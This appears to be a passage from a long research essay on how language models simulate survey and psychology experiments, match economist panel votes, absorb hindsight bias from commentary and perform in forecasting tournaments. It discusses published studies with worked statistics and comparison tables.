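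Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, with 469 effects from 70 American survey experiments. The original researchers had preregistered all 70, recording their plans before collecting data, which leaves less room for selective reporting. GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and the difference between the simulated responses was its predicted effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts.

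The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so the model wasn't just recalling results. This is the best evidence in this field that imitation can produce knowledge the sources didn't state. In a second archive of 606 effects from 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, but so were those of expert forecasters. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, combining GPT-4's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. This suggests that their errors were partly independent.

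A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects well, but it can still get their size wrong. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Bickley notes that GPT-4's predictions were about twice as large as the real effects.

Survey experiments may also suit a language model unusually well because it only has to predict what people will say after reading a message, whereas ego depletion experiments require it to predict how long they will keep working at a puzzle. Lehr (2024) reports that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success with highly novel data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that simulation generally fails when a scenario is too far from the training text. GPT-4 had not been trained on Ashokkumar's unpublished experiments, but its training text probably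 included many similar surveys.

### Simulated subjects and published effects

Some researchers want to replace human participants with models, because simulated people are cheap and never get tired. They usually check the method by repeating published experiments. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024). The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects and 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Yeykelis and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play 19,447 consumers in 45 marketing studies, and it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 27% of the interactions.

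Agreement with published papers is an odd goal in a field where many published findings are wrong. If only 60 of 100 published effects are real, a model that reproduces 77 must be reproducing at least 17 that don't exist. Claude may also have been trained on the papers, since the marketing studies appeared between January 2023 and May 2024 and the version tested dates from June 2024. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) points out that few of these comparisons allow for errors in the human results. It also cites a review, *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that only one of 53 studies, the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, had tested models on new scenarios.

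In Cui and colleagues' simulations, the models also produced a significant effect 68–83% of the time when the original experiment with people had reported none. A significant result in a simulation is therefore very weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. If half of all hypotheses are true, and a model finds a significant effect for 77% of the true ones and 75% of the false ones, a positive simulation raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 50% to about 51%.

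Cui and colleagues suggest that the simulated data may contain less random noise, and some of the original studies could indeed have missed a small effect. But that noise is part of what an experiment measures. The effect size d is the difference between groups divided by how much individuals vary, and models vary far less than people. If two groups differ by half a point on a seven-point scale, d is 0.33 when the standard deviation is 1.5 and 5 when it is 0.1.

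At their two lowest temperatures, Saynova and colleagues found 12 effects larger than 4, including one of 21.6, while no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2. Raising the temperature usually reduced the effects, but it also produced more unusable answers.

Cui and colleagues found that simulated effects were two to three times as large as the published ones. Since published effects are often too large already, the simulated ones could be even further from the truth. Models may exaggerate because they learned from an exaggerated literature. This would fit with GPT-4 doubling the size of survey effects, since the Open Science Collaboration found published effects about twice as large as those in its replications. But the low variety of the models' answers would also inflate standardized effects, and a model may overreact to whatever differs between two prompts. Nobody has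 yet separated these causes. One way would be to check whether models exaggerate more in subjects with stronger publication bias.

A finding that failed to replicate provides a more direct test, because the published effect and the best estimate of the true one differ. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) compares the original studies, Many Labs 2 and answers from GPT-3.5. Four of its comparisons came out as follows:

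| Claimed effect | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured events make people more willing to pursue goals | Found | Not found | Not found |
| Describing people as consumers lowers trust | Found | Found | Not found |
| People judge an action as more intentional when it involves gay rather than straight kissing | Found | Not found | Opposite effect |
| People think their own choice is more common than others do | Found | Found | Found |

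The model did not reproduce the published effect for either of the two findings that failed to replicate. Its result matched the replication for the first finding, but matched neither the original study nor the replication for the second, perhaps because later training had made its answers about sexual orientation more cautious. Cui and colleagues also found that simulations did worse on sensitive subjects such as race and gender.

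Wong and Maier report pilot results on a similar set of studies in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*. When they gave the models varied personalities and backgrounds, the simulations agreed with Many Labs 2 on 55.6% of the findings that had replicated but only 14.3% of those that had failed. The second figure is probably one study in seven. In the other six, the models may have repeated the published effect or produced a significant effect in the opposite direction, since either would count as disagreement.

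Hullman and colleagues recommend using new human data to correct the simulation. For an average, the correction works like this:

corrected average = average of many simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

The last term comes from a smaller sample for which the researchers have both real and simulated answers. Suppose 10,000 simulated people show an effect of 0.60. In a trial with 400 real people the effect is 0.25, but simulating those same people gives 0.55. The simulation is too high by 0.30, and subtracting this from 0.60 gives a corrected effect of 0.30. The simulated answers make the estimate more precise only if they follow people's answers fairly closely.

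### Famous failures and obscure ones

A current model will probably report that ego depletion failed to replicate, because newspapers, psychology courses and popular web pages such as Greenberg's covered the failure, and many of those pages state the correction plainly. Readers who test a chatbot with ego depletion or power posing may conclude that its answers about psychology are careful in general.

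Most findings that failed to replicate have had no such publicity. The Open Science Collaboration's paper mainly summarizes its 100 studies statistically, and the individual replication reports are on a project website. For many of the lesser-known studies, the original paper and the articles citing it probably outnumber any mentions of the failed replication. A model could describe the replication crisis accurately and then cite one of these studies to a user who asks how to run a meeting.

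A model might still rate an obscure finding as doubtful, even with no report of its failure in the training data, if the finding conflicts with what the model has learned about people. GPT-4's success with unpublished experiments makes this plausible. The simulations that found effects in most null experiments are evidence against it, though a model may do better when asked to assess a study than when asked to simulate the study's participants.

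Researchers could compare these possibilities by asking a model, in the same words, about famous failures, obscure failures and successful replications from the same projects. If its answers cast doubt only on the famous failures, it would probably have learned which studies have a bad reputation. If they cast doubt on the successes just as often, it would have learned to treat psychology findings in general as doubtful. Replications finished after the model's cutoff would be the fairest material, because the model could have seen older results in training, such as those of Many Labs 2, which have been online since 2018.

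## Model answers compared with surveys of economists and other experts

Researchers can use surveys of experts to check how closely a model's answers match the opinion of a field. In economics, the best-known survey is the Clark Center panel at the University of Chicago, formerly called the IGM panel. Its members are prominent academic economists who vote on short statements about the economy and public policy.

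### What a panel vote records

Each economist chooses one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or gives no opinion. They also rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and can add a comment. The center publishes every vote by name, along with a version of the results weighted by confidence:

weighted share of an answer = total confidence of those who chose it / total confidence of everyone who voted

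One proposition in the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* was that ten years of AI use would substantially raise income growth in the United States and Western Europe over the following two decades. Of the 38 economists who voted, 19 were uncertain, 18 agreed and one disagreed. Caroline Hoxby voted "uncertain" with a confidence of 10, explaining, "I am confident that this is uncertain." William Nordhaus, who disagreed, reported a confidence of 7, so weighting votes by confidence raised the share for "disagree" from 2.6% to 4.0%.

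Nobody will know for about thirty years whether the proposition is true, so a model's agreement with the panel today shows only that it predicted what economists think, not that it can predict growth.

### Fifteen models and 885 propositions

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek with the center's American, European and finance panels. They used 885 propositions from November 2011 to January 2026 and 45,983 responses from 179 economists. They prompted each model, at a temperature of 0, to answer as an expert academic economist, choose one of the five answers, explain it in a sentence or two and rate its confidence.

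For each proposition, the researchers treated the economists' most common vote as the correct answer, without weighting votes by confidence. Under this rule, the correct answer to the AI proposition is "uncertain", which won by one vote. A model that answered "agree" would be marked wrong, although 18 of the 38 economists gave that answer.

| Model | Matched the most common vote | Within one step of it | Correlation with the economists' average |
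|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 64.6% | 95.4% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 96.4% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 94.0% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 85.1% | 0.65 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 78.0% | 0.66 |

The panel's own members matched the most common vote only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models matched it more often. This is strong evidence that the models had learned the profession's typical views. The figures in the third column are weaker evidence, because a model that always answered "uncertain" would be within one step of the most common vote unless that vote was one of the two extremes.

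The models also reported more confidence than the economists, averaging 7.5 out of 10 compared with 5.8. Gürdal and Torul call the models overconfident because every model's stated confidence was higher than its rate of matching the panel. But an economist who confidently rejects a mistaken consensus would also count as overconfident by this measure. All 15 models were less likely to agree with economists who reported high confidence, apparently because those economists more often held minority views.

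### Newer questions and divided panels

The models matched the panel less often on propositions from after 2019. Gürdal and Torul attribute this to disagreement among the economists. When they accounted for that disagreement, the yearly increase in the models' error fell from 0.007 points to 0.002 on the five-point scale. Even without that adjustment, the error grew by only about a tenth of a point over 14 years.

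Disagreement among the experts had a much clearer effect. The researchers conclude that models depend on a clear consensus in their training text. The scoring may explain part of the effect, because even a well-informed person has a good chance of missing the most common vote when a panel splits 19 to 18.

The researchers tested whether models had memorized old answers by comparing two older models' errors on propositions from just before and just after their knowledge cutoffs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.213 points at its cutoff, an increase that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku's error fell by 0.053 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.664).

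Gemini may have learned the earlier votes directly, since the center posts them online, or its training data may have contained more about the older subjects in general. The test covered two models and they gave opposite results, so it is weak evidence about newer systems. It also can't show that Gemini became less accurate about the economy after its cutoff, because the researchers measured its error against the panel's votes.

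### The missing disagreement

A model could match the center of expert opinion and still misrepresent how much experts disagree. The percentages below leave out economists who gave no opinion:

| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.8% | 2.7% |

The models almost never strongly agreed, and they answered "uncertain" about half as often as the economists did. The rate of "uncertain" answers varied by company, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 32.9% and Grok 4.1 at 0.7%.

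On average, two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Five chatbots will therefore give much less independent advice about a disputed policy than five economists would, and the chatbots' agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

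The temperature of 0 explains some of this, because the model then gives its most probable answer every time, even when another is almost as probable. Later training, such as tuning on human feedback, may also concentrate the probability on fewer answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) reports that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model tuned this way, put most of its probability on a single option in opinion surveys where people's answers varied.

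Giving a model more information about each person can restore some of the spread in its answers. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of particular companies on particular dates and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. They instructed it to ignore later events, to guard against look-ahead leakage, and compared its answers with 6,075 real ones from 2002 to 2025. The model's answers averaged 56.6, close to the executives' 60.1.

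Within a typical quarter, GPT-5.4's simulated answers varied 75% as much as the executives' real ones. The figure was 26% for executives answering the survey for the first time and 90% when the prompt included an executive's earlier answers. The model's scores explained about 10% of the variation in the real answers when it had no earlier answers, and 49% when it had more than three. So most of what the model got right about individual executives came from their earlier answers, and a company's industry, size and location were poor substitutes.

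### Physicists and philosophers

Philosophers disagree about more of their field's basic questions than economists do. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) used a survey on whether science describes the world as it really is. In it, 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist," from 0 to 100. The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate each respondent. The model was released before the survey was published, so it couldn't have memorized the results.

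The model's average rating for a statement differed from the physicists' by 8.4 points and from the philosophers' by 8.9. The result for philosophers is less surprising because their prompts included each philosopher's own position in the debate, while the physicists' prompts gave only their field, experience and type of research.

The distributions were much less alike. Simulated ratings clustered around a middle value, while human ratings were often spread across the whole scale or concentrated at one end. If half a profession rates a statement 10 and the other half rates it 90, a model that always gives 50 matches the average exactly, even though nobody in the profession chose that rating.

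In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) tested seven models on the PhilPapers survey, which covers 100 questions from across philosophy. The models impersonated 277 real philosophers, using profiles that listed the philosophers' specialties and education. On a typical question, the philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. The comparison is imperfect because the philosophers had answered only 19% of the questions, while the models answered 36% to 70%.

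The models also exaggerated the differences between specialists. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. A model may learn this association from books about Aristotle, then apply it to nearly every specialist in ancient philosophy.

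Models don't always follow the majority of philosophers when asked for their own views. According to Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?*, David Freeborn gave several models the same survey and found that they often agreed with one another where philosophers were divided. Unlike the philosophers, the models also tended to favor vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes.

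### Market and interventionist answers

The evidence on whether models lean toward free markets or government intervention is mixed. Gürdal and Torul found that 10 of their 15 models agreed more with economists from Chicago and the Hoover Institution, who tend to favor markets, than with those from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. The differences were at most a few percentage points. But on questions where Daron Acemoglu of MIT and John Cochrane of Hoover disagreed, 14 of the 15 models gave explanations closer to a simulated Acemoglu's than to a simulated Cochrane's. Claude wrote both simulated economists' explanations, so this result depends partly on how well Claude imitates them.

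Chupilkin (2025) concluded in *Left Leaning Models* that models lean left on economic policy. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) reports that most models leaned only slightly to one side on economic topics, but the Chinese models Qwen and GLM strongly favored socialist views.

These studies measure opinions, but *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 20 models could predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics and finance journals. The paper used language models to identify findings on which market-oriented and interventionist economists would expect different results. The published result matched one of the two expectations in 878 cases. The models were right on 70.3% of the findings that fit the interventionist view and 59.8% of those that fit the market view. Seventeen of the 20 models did better on the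 interventionist findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the market ones.

The researchers describe the gap as ideological bias, but guessing could produce one of the same size. Of the 878 published results, 57.7% fit the interventionist view. Suppose a model knows 30% of the results and guesses the rest in that proportion:

- On interventionist findings it is right 30% + 70% × 57.7% = 70.4% of the time.
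- On market findings it is right 30% + 70% × 42.3% = 59.6% of the time.

Those figures are almost identical to the real averages. However, the guessing model's mistakes would be split evenly between the two sides, while the real models' mistakes leaned slightly toward the interventionist side. A small bias may therefore remain, but most of the gap could come from imitating the balance of published findings, which would include any publication bias in economics.

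### When the experts are wrong

Suppose a panel of experts voted yes or no on 100 propositions whose answers are now known, and the majority was right on 85. A model that always copies the majority is also right on 85. A model that disagrees with the majority only on its 15 mistakes is right on all 100. A test that scores models by their agreement with the panel would give the first model 100% and the second 85%, ranking the less accurate model higher.

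To detect inherited error, researchers need to test models on the 15 propositions the panel got wrong, or on others where the evidence has changed since the vote. Gürdal and Torul did not identify such propositions, and they acknowledge that their scoring treats the dominant view as correct. Many of the panel's propositions would be hard to use this way because they involve value judgments or effects that nobody can observe directly.

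Forecasts can be checked against what happened. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters while playing 2,368 different economic experts. For the years 2013 to 2023, its median forecast of the next year's inflation missed by 0.95 percentage points on average, compared with 1.00 for the real forecasters' median. The descriptions of the experts made no measurable difference to accuracy. The simulated forecasters also hardly disagreed with one another. Their forecasts of next year's inflation had a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 for the real panel.

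GPT-4o's training text covered most of those years, including the inflation surge of 2022, yet its errors were about as large as the experts'. The prompts included recent economic data and the central bank's latest statement, and the model's forecasts seem to have depended more on these than on the training text's record of later events. In this case the model shared the experts' errors because its forecasts were based on much the same information.

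*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes a real-time test in which models estimate economic figures such as inflation and unemployment before their release. The researchers compare the models' estimates with those of the Federal Reserve and of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, which can show whether models and economists miss in the same direction. They found no evidence that the models were copying the economists' estimates.

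### Minimum wages and jobs

Economists' views on minimum wages have changed a lot. Textbooks long taught that a minimum wage reduces employment, because employers hire fewer workers when labor costs more. In a survey published in 1979, about 90% of American economists agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers.

In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighboring Pennsylvania left its own unchanged. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after the increase. They estimated its effect by subtracting one change from the other:

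effect = (New Jersey after − New Jersey before) − (Pennsylvania after − Pennsylvania before)

Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time jobs, rose by about 0.6 in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania. The estimated effect was therefore a gain of about 2.8 jobs per restaurant, whereas the textbook predicted a loss. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records from restaurants in the same states and found that employment had fallen.

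Many later studies continued the dispute over whether minimum wages reduce employment. One explanation for small or absent job losses is that employers with few competitors can hold wages down, so a moderate minimum raises pay while still leaving it profitable to keep workers. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses minimum wages as an example of an effect whose direction can vary with regulation, enforcement and market conditions.

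In 2013 the Clark Center panel considered whether a federal minimum wage of $9 would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and most of the rest were uncertain. The 1979 survey used a more general question and a broader group, so comparing the two results doesn't measure the change exactly. The error was to treat job losses as a rule that holds almost everywhere. The later research did not show that minimum wages never reduce employment, and a high enough minimum surely would.

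Suppose a model's training text has 6,000 passages on the question from before 1994, 90% of which predict job losses, and 4,000 later passages, 35% of which predict them. In total, 6,800 of the 10,000 passages predict losses. A model that had learned these frequencies would predict losses every time at a temperature near zero, although 65% of the later passages don't.

The real proportions are unknown, and much of the text on the web is recent. The dispute is also famous, so a current model will probably describe it when asked what research has found about minimum wages. Asking for help with a decision would test the model better. For example, a restaurant owner might ask how many staff to cut when the minimum rises by 50 cents, or a council member might ask for a memo on how many jobs the town will lose. Both requests are based on the old rule, much as the teachers' requests in the neuromyth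 study were based on the belief that learning styles are real.

Models may also be poor at predicting that a minimum wage will have little effect. In *EconCausal*, models correctly predicted 78% of positive effects and 64% of negative ones, but only 19% of results reported as not statistically significant. Such results were uncommon in the benchmark, so predicting a direction was usually the better guess. When the prompt included a related study from another setting with a different result, accuracy was 44%, about 12 percentage points lower than without it. A model could make the same mistake with the New Jersey result by treating the effect of one state's increase as a forecast for every other increase.

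A current model could therefore err in either direction, by repeating the old rule or by assuming that any minimum wage increase is harmless. Researchers could test this by describing the settings of new minimum wage studies to models whose training ended before the results appeared, then comparing predicted and measured effects. They could also test a model trained only on writing from before 1992 to isolate the influence of older text. Copyright makes such a model difficult to train, since most economics writing from the decades when the old rule was dominant is still protected.

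## Political and economic commentary written with hindsight

Economists on the Clark Center panel often vote before anyone knows how a policy will turn out. Much political and economic commentary appears afterward, when the writer already knows which bank failed or which government fell. Knowing the outcome can lead to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. Commentators who write in advance can stay overconfident for years if nobody scores their forecasts.

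### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that reported an outcome as fact, with a different outcome for each group, so three of those groups got a false report.

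| Outcome of the war | Estimate with no outcome reported | Estimate when students read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts students considered relevant. Those who read that the British had won rated the fact that the officers were slow to learn caution 5.78 out of 7 for relevance, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

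When people learn that an outcome happened, some of the increase in the probability they give it can be reasonable, because the outcome is evidence. Someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars might put their chances in such a war at 50%, and raise that to 60% after they won a fifth. Fischhoff's second experiment is more convincing because he told students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated what they would have known.

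Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. People may be able to set an outcome aside when asked. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, the average estimate for the actual outcome fell from 58.85% to 49.22% when participants switched from judging with hindsight to judging as if in advance.

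### Tetlock's 284 experts

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, because people who find the past unsurprising underestimate how much they still have to learn. According to *the peculiar blindness of experts* (2019), Tetlock tested how well experts could predict future events by collecting 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years from 284 experts, who averaged more than 12 years of experience in their specialties.

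Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Experts divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that specialists were barely more accurate than chimps throwing darts. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did better than the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models did much better.

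Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, and "foxes", who combine many smaller ones and change their minds more readily. In *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' predictions explain 20% of the variation in outcomes, while the worst hedgehogs' explain less than 7%. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them. The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock was too hard on experts because he had left out easy questions on which they would clearly have beaten random guessing.

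Forecasters with the biggest media profiles did especially badly, according to PaperBackSwap's summary of Tetlock's book. They also supply more of the text a language model learns from, because they publish more and other writers quote them more. Abreu and colleagues showed that a model can outperform its sources if people write more about what they get right. But in political commentary, the people who supply the most text may be wrong most often.

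### How hindsight builds up in a text collection

Writers publish far more explanations of a crisis after it happens than warnings or doubts before it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for biased passages in news, lists typical signs of hindsight, such as "it was always clear that" and quoting early warnings while ignoring the uncertainty of the time. A fair account would include the disagreement among analysts before the crisis.

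Suppose 1,000 economists publish forecasts in the year before a banking crisis, and 50 of them warn of it. Later writers quote each warning 20 times and each of the other forecasts once. The warnings then make up 1,000 of the 1,950 quotations, or 51%, although only 5% of the economists warned of the crisis. The real proportions in training text are unknown.

Fact-checking would not remove this error, because the crisis happened and the quotations are accurate. A model trained on such text could describe the crisis correctly but greatly overestimate how likely it had seemed a year earlier.

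### Later events in forecasts with an earlier date

One way to test a model for hindsight is to repeat Fischhoff's experiment on it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) compares a model's estimates with and without the true value in the prompt, and counts a shift toward that value as hindsight bias. This measures the effect of the prompt, but can't detect whether the model already learned the outcome in training.

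Economists need to detect such *look-ahead leakage* when they ask a model to forecast from a past date. Many instruct the model to ignore later events, as Graham, Harvey and Jha did when GPT-5.4 played financial officers. In *Representative Agents in Disguise*, Rillo (2025) tested whether this works. With the cutoff set to June 2010, Rillo asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B whether Twitter had been renamed X. The model correctly answered "no", but its written reasoning mentioned that the change happened in 2023.

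Rillo then asked two larger models for an inflation forecast and a list of economic risks, 250 times each, as of June 2018 and again as of June 2019. No response to the 2018 prompt mentioned "COVID-19" or "pandemic". For the 2019 prompt, 0.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers mentioned either term, and 11.6% of its responses did when Rillo included the reasoning text. With a wider list of terms, the share including reasoning text rose to 95.6%.

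The 95.6% figure is a poor measure of leakage because the wider list includes "supply chain", an ordinary business risk in 2019. The same list matched 79.6% of the responses from 2018, which forecast a year without COVID. The 11.6% figure is better evidence of leakage. But some of that reasoning may have mentioned the pandemic only to rule it out, as with Twitter, so the figure doesn't prove that leakage changed the forecasts.

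### A model that stopped before the inflation surge

A model's training text can't give it hindsight about events that happened after the text ended. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025), in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training text ended in September 2021, before British inflation rose sharply. They had it answer as respondents to a Bank of England survey from November 2022 and February 2023. The February prompts included recent annual price rises of 17% for food and 88% for energy. From 1989 to September 2021, the averages were 2.4% and 4.2%.

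The model's answers followed both the survey and the official statistics fairly well at short horizons, but the prompt contained most of the information needed to produce them. Weighting the four inflation figures in the February prompt by their share of household spending gives about 9.9%, close to the official 9.2%. The study therefore tested how the model interpreted a surge already under way and gives little evidence about whether the model could have predicted one.

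The model was also unusually sensitive to food prices, as British households are. Hindsight can't explain this, but imitation can, because Anesti and colleagues had told the model to pretend to be a particular member of the public. This is a bias of the general public, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also copy economists' mistakes.

### A historical backtest in astronomy

In a *historical backtest*, researchers ask for predictions based only on material from before a past date, then score them against what happened later. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, backtested research questions in astronomy. GPT-4.1 read abstracts from before 2021 and proposed questions, and an AI judge checked whether papers from 2021 to 2026 had taken them up. For comparison, Mao's software also searched for pairs of older abstracts with conflicting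 claims about the same object, such as whether a planet's atmosphere contained a certain molecule.

| Source of the 125 questions | Taken up by later papers | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen claims | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Conflicting abstracts, fixed wording | 77% | 25% | 2.4% |
| Conflicting abstracts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

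The questions GPT-4.1 wrote used language close to that of the later papers, and nearly all were about something astronomers later studied. But only 5% named a specific object, and later papers answered GPT-4.1's questions about as often as questions built from random claims. Similarly, a model's economic outlook could seem to have foreseen a crash because it mentioned banks and house prices the year before, even if it predicted nothing definite.

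Mao also moved the starting date. If GPT-4.1 had been recalling later discoveries, astronomers should have answered a smaller share of its questions once the scoring period fell after its training, but they answered 16.0% of those from 2024, compared with 14.7% of those from the three earlier dates. All these percentages depend heavily on the judge. Two human raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although the main comparisons did not reverse under other AI judges.

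### A separate model for each year

Training a series of models, each only on text up to the end of one year, keeps hindsight out of the training data. To forecast 2008, researchers would use the model trained on text up to the end of 2007, and for 2009 they would use the next one. Neither model was trained on text about the outcome of the year it forecasts, so neither has to ignore that outcome. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit for hindsight in dated decisions, cites several projects of this kind, including DatedGPT. Rillo notes that such models are expensive and not widely available. Like vintage models, they also depend on accurate dates for every document.

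A series of models trained on text up to different years would allow a version of Fischhoff's experiment in which the model learns the outcome from its training text. Suppose the 2007 model gives a banking crisis a 5% chance, and the 2010 model, told to answer as of 2007, gives it 40%. The 35-point difference measures the effect of three more years of text, although some of it may reflect a better understanding of banks rather than hindsight. The 2007 model would be free of hindsight but would still have learned the consensus of 2007, including whatever most economists had wrong.

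### Do models copy commentators' confidence?

There is little direct evidence, though models can be overconfident about the future. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on scientific advances made after their training cutoffs. When asked whether a described advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the models were substantially overconfident in general.

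But Wu and colleagues did not trace this overconfidence to the training text. The models in Gürdal and Torul's study were more confident than the economists, so it is less likely that they simply copied academic economists. The models may have learned from more assertive writers, or later training may have made them sound surer.

No one seems to have tested directly whether models learn to repeat single-cause stories from commentators. Researchers could train two small models on the same news archive, but remove the retrospective articles from one model's training data. They could then describe a new crisis to both models and compare how many causes each gives and how inevitable the crisis sounds.

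### Forecasts that somebody scores

Forecasting tournaments give the feedback that most commentary lacks. Organizers commonly score each forecast with the Brier score:

penalty = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events of some kind happen 60% of the time, a forecaster who always gives 60% has an average penalty of 0.24. A confident columnist who always gives 95% averages about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for someone who admits to having no idea and answers 50% every time.

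AI systems have become good at these tournaments. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so combining more models doesn't help if most of them are weak or make the same mistakes.

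On another test, ForecastBench, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. Harford reports that superforecasters, the people with the best records in Tetlock's later research, score 68.9, and the best specialized AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score just over 61. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so this comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty.

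These results are strong evidence that models trained on pundits need not forecast like pundits. They also suggest that imitation isn't enough to forecast well, because the untuned models do about as well as ordinary people. The leading system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

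Some of the text that models imitate is also better than punditry. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some very important areas. A model that learned to imitate these crowds would usually be well calibrated.

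### What forecasters expected of AI

Even good forecasters can share a mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
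|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
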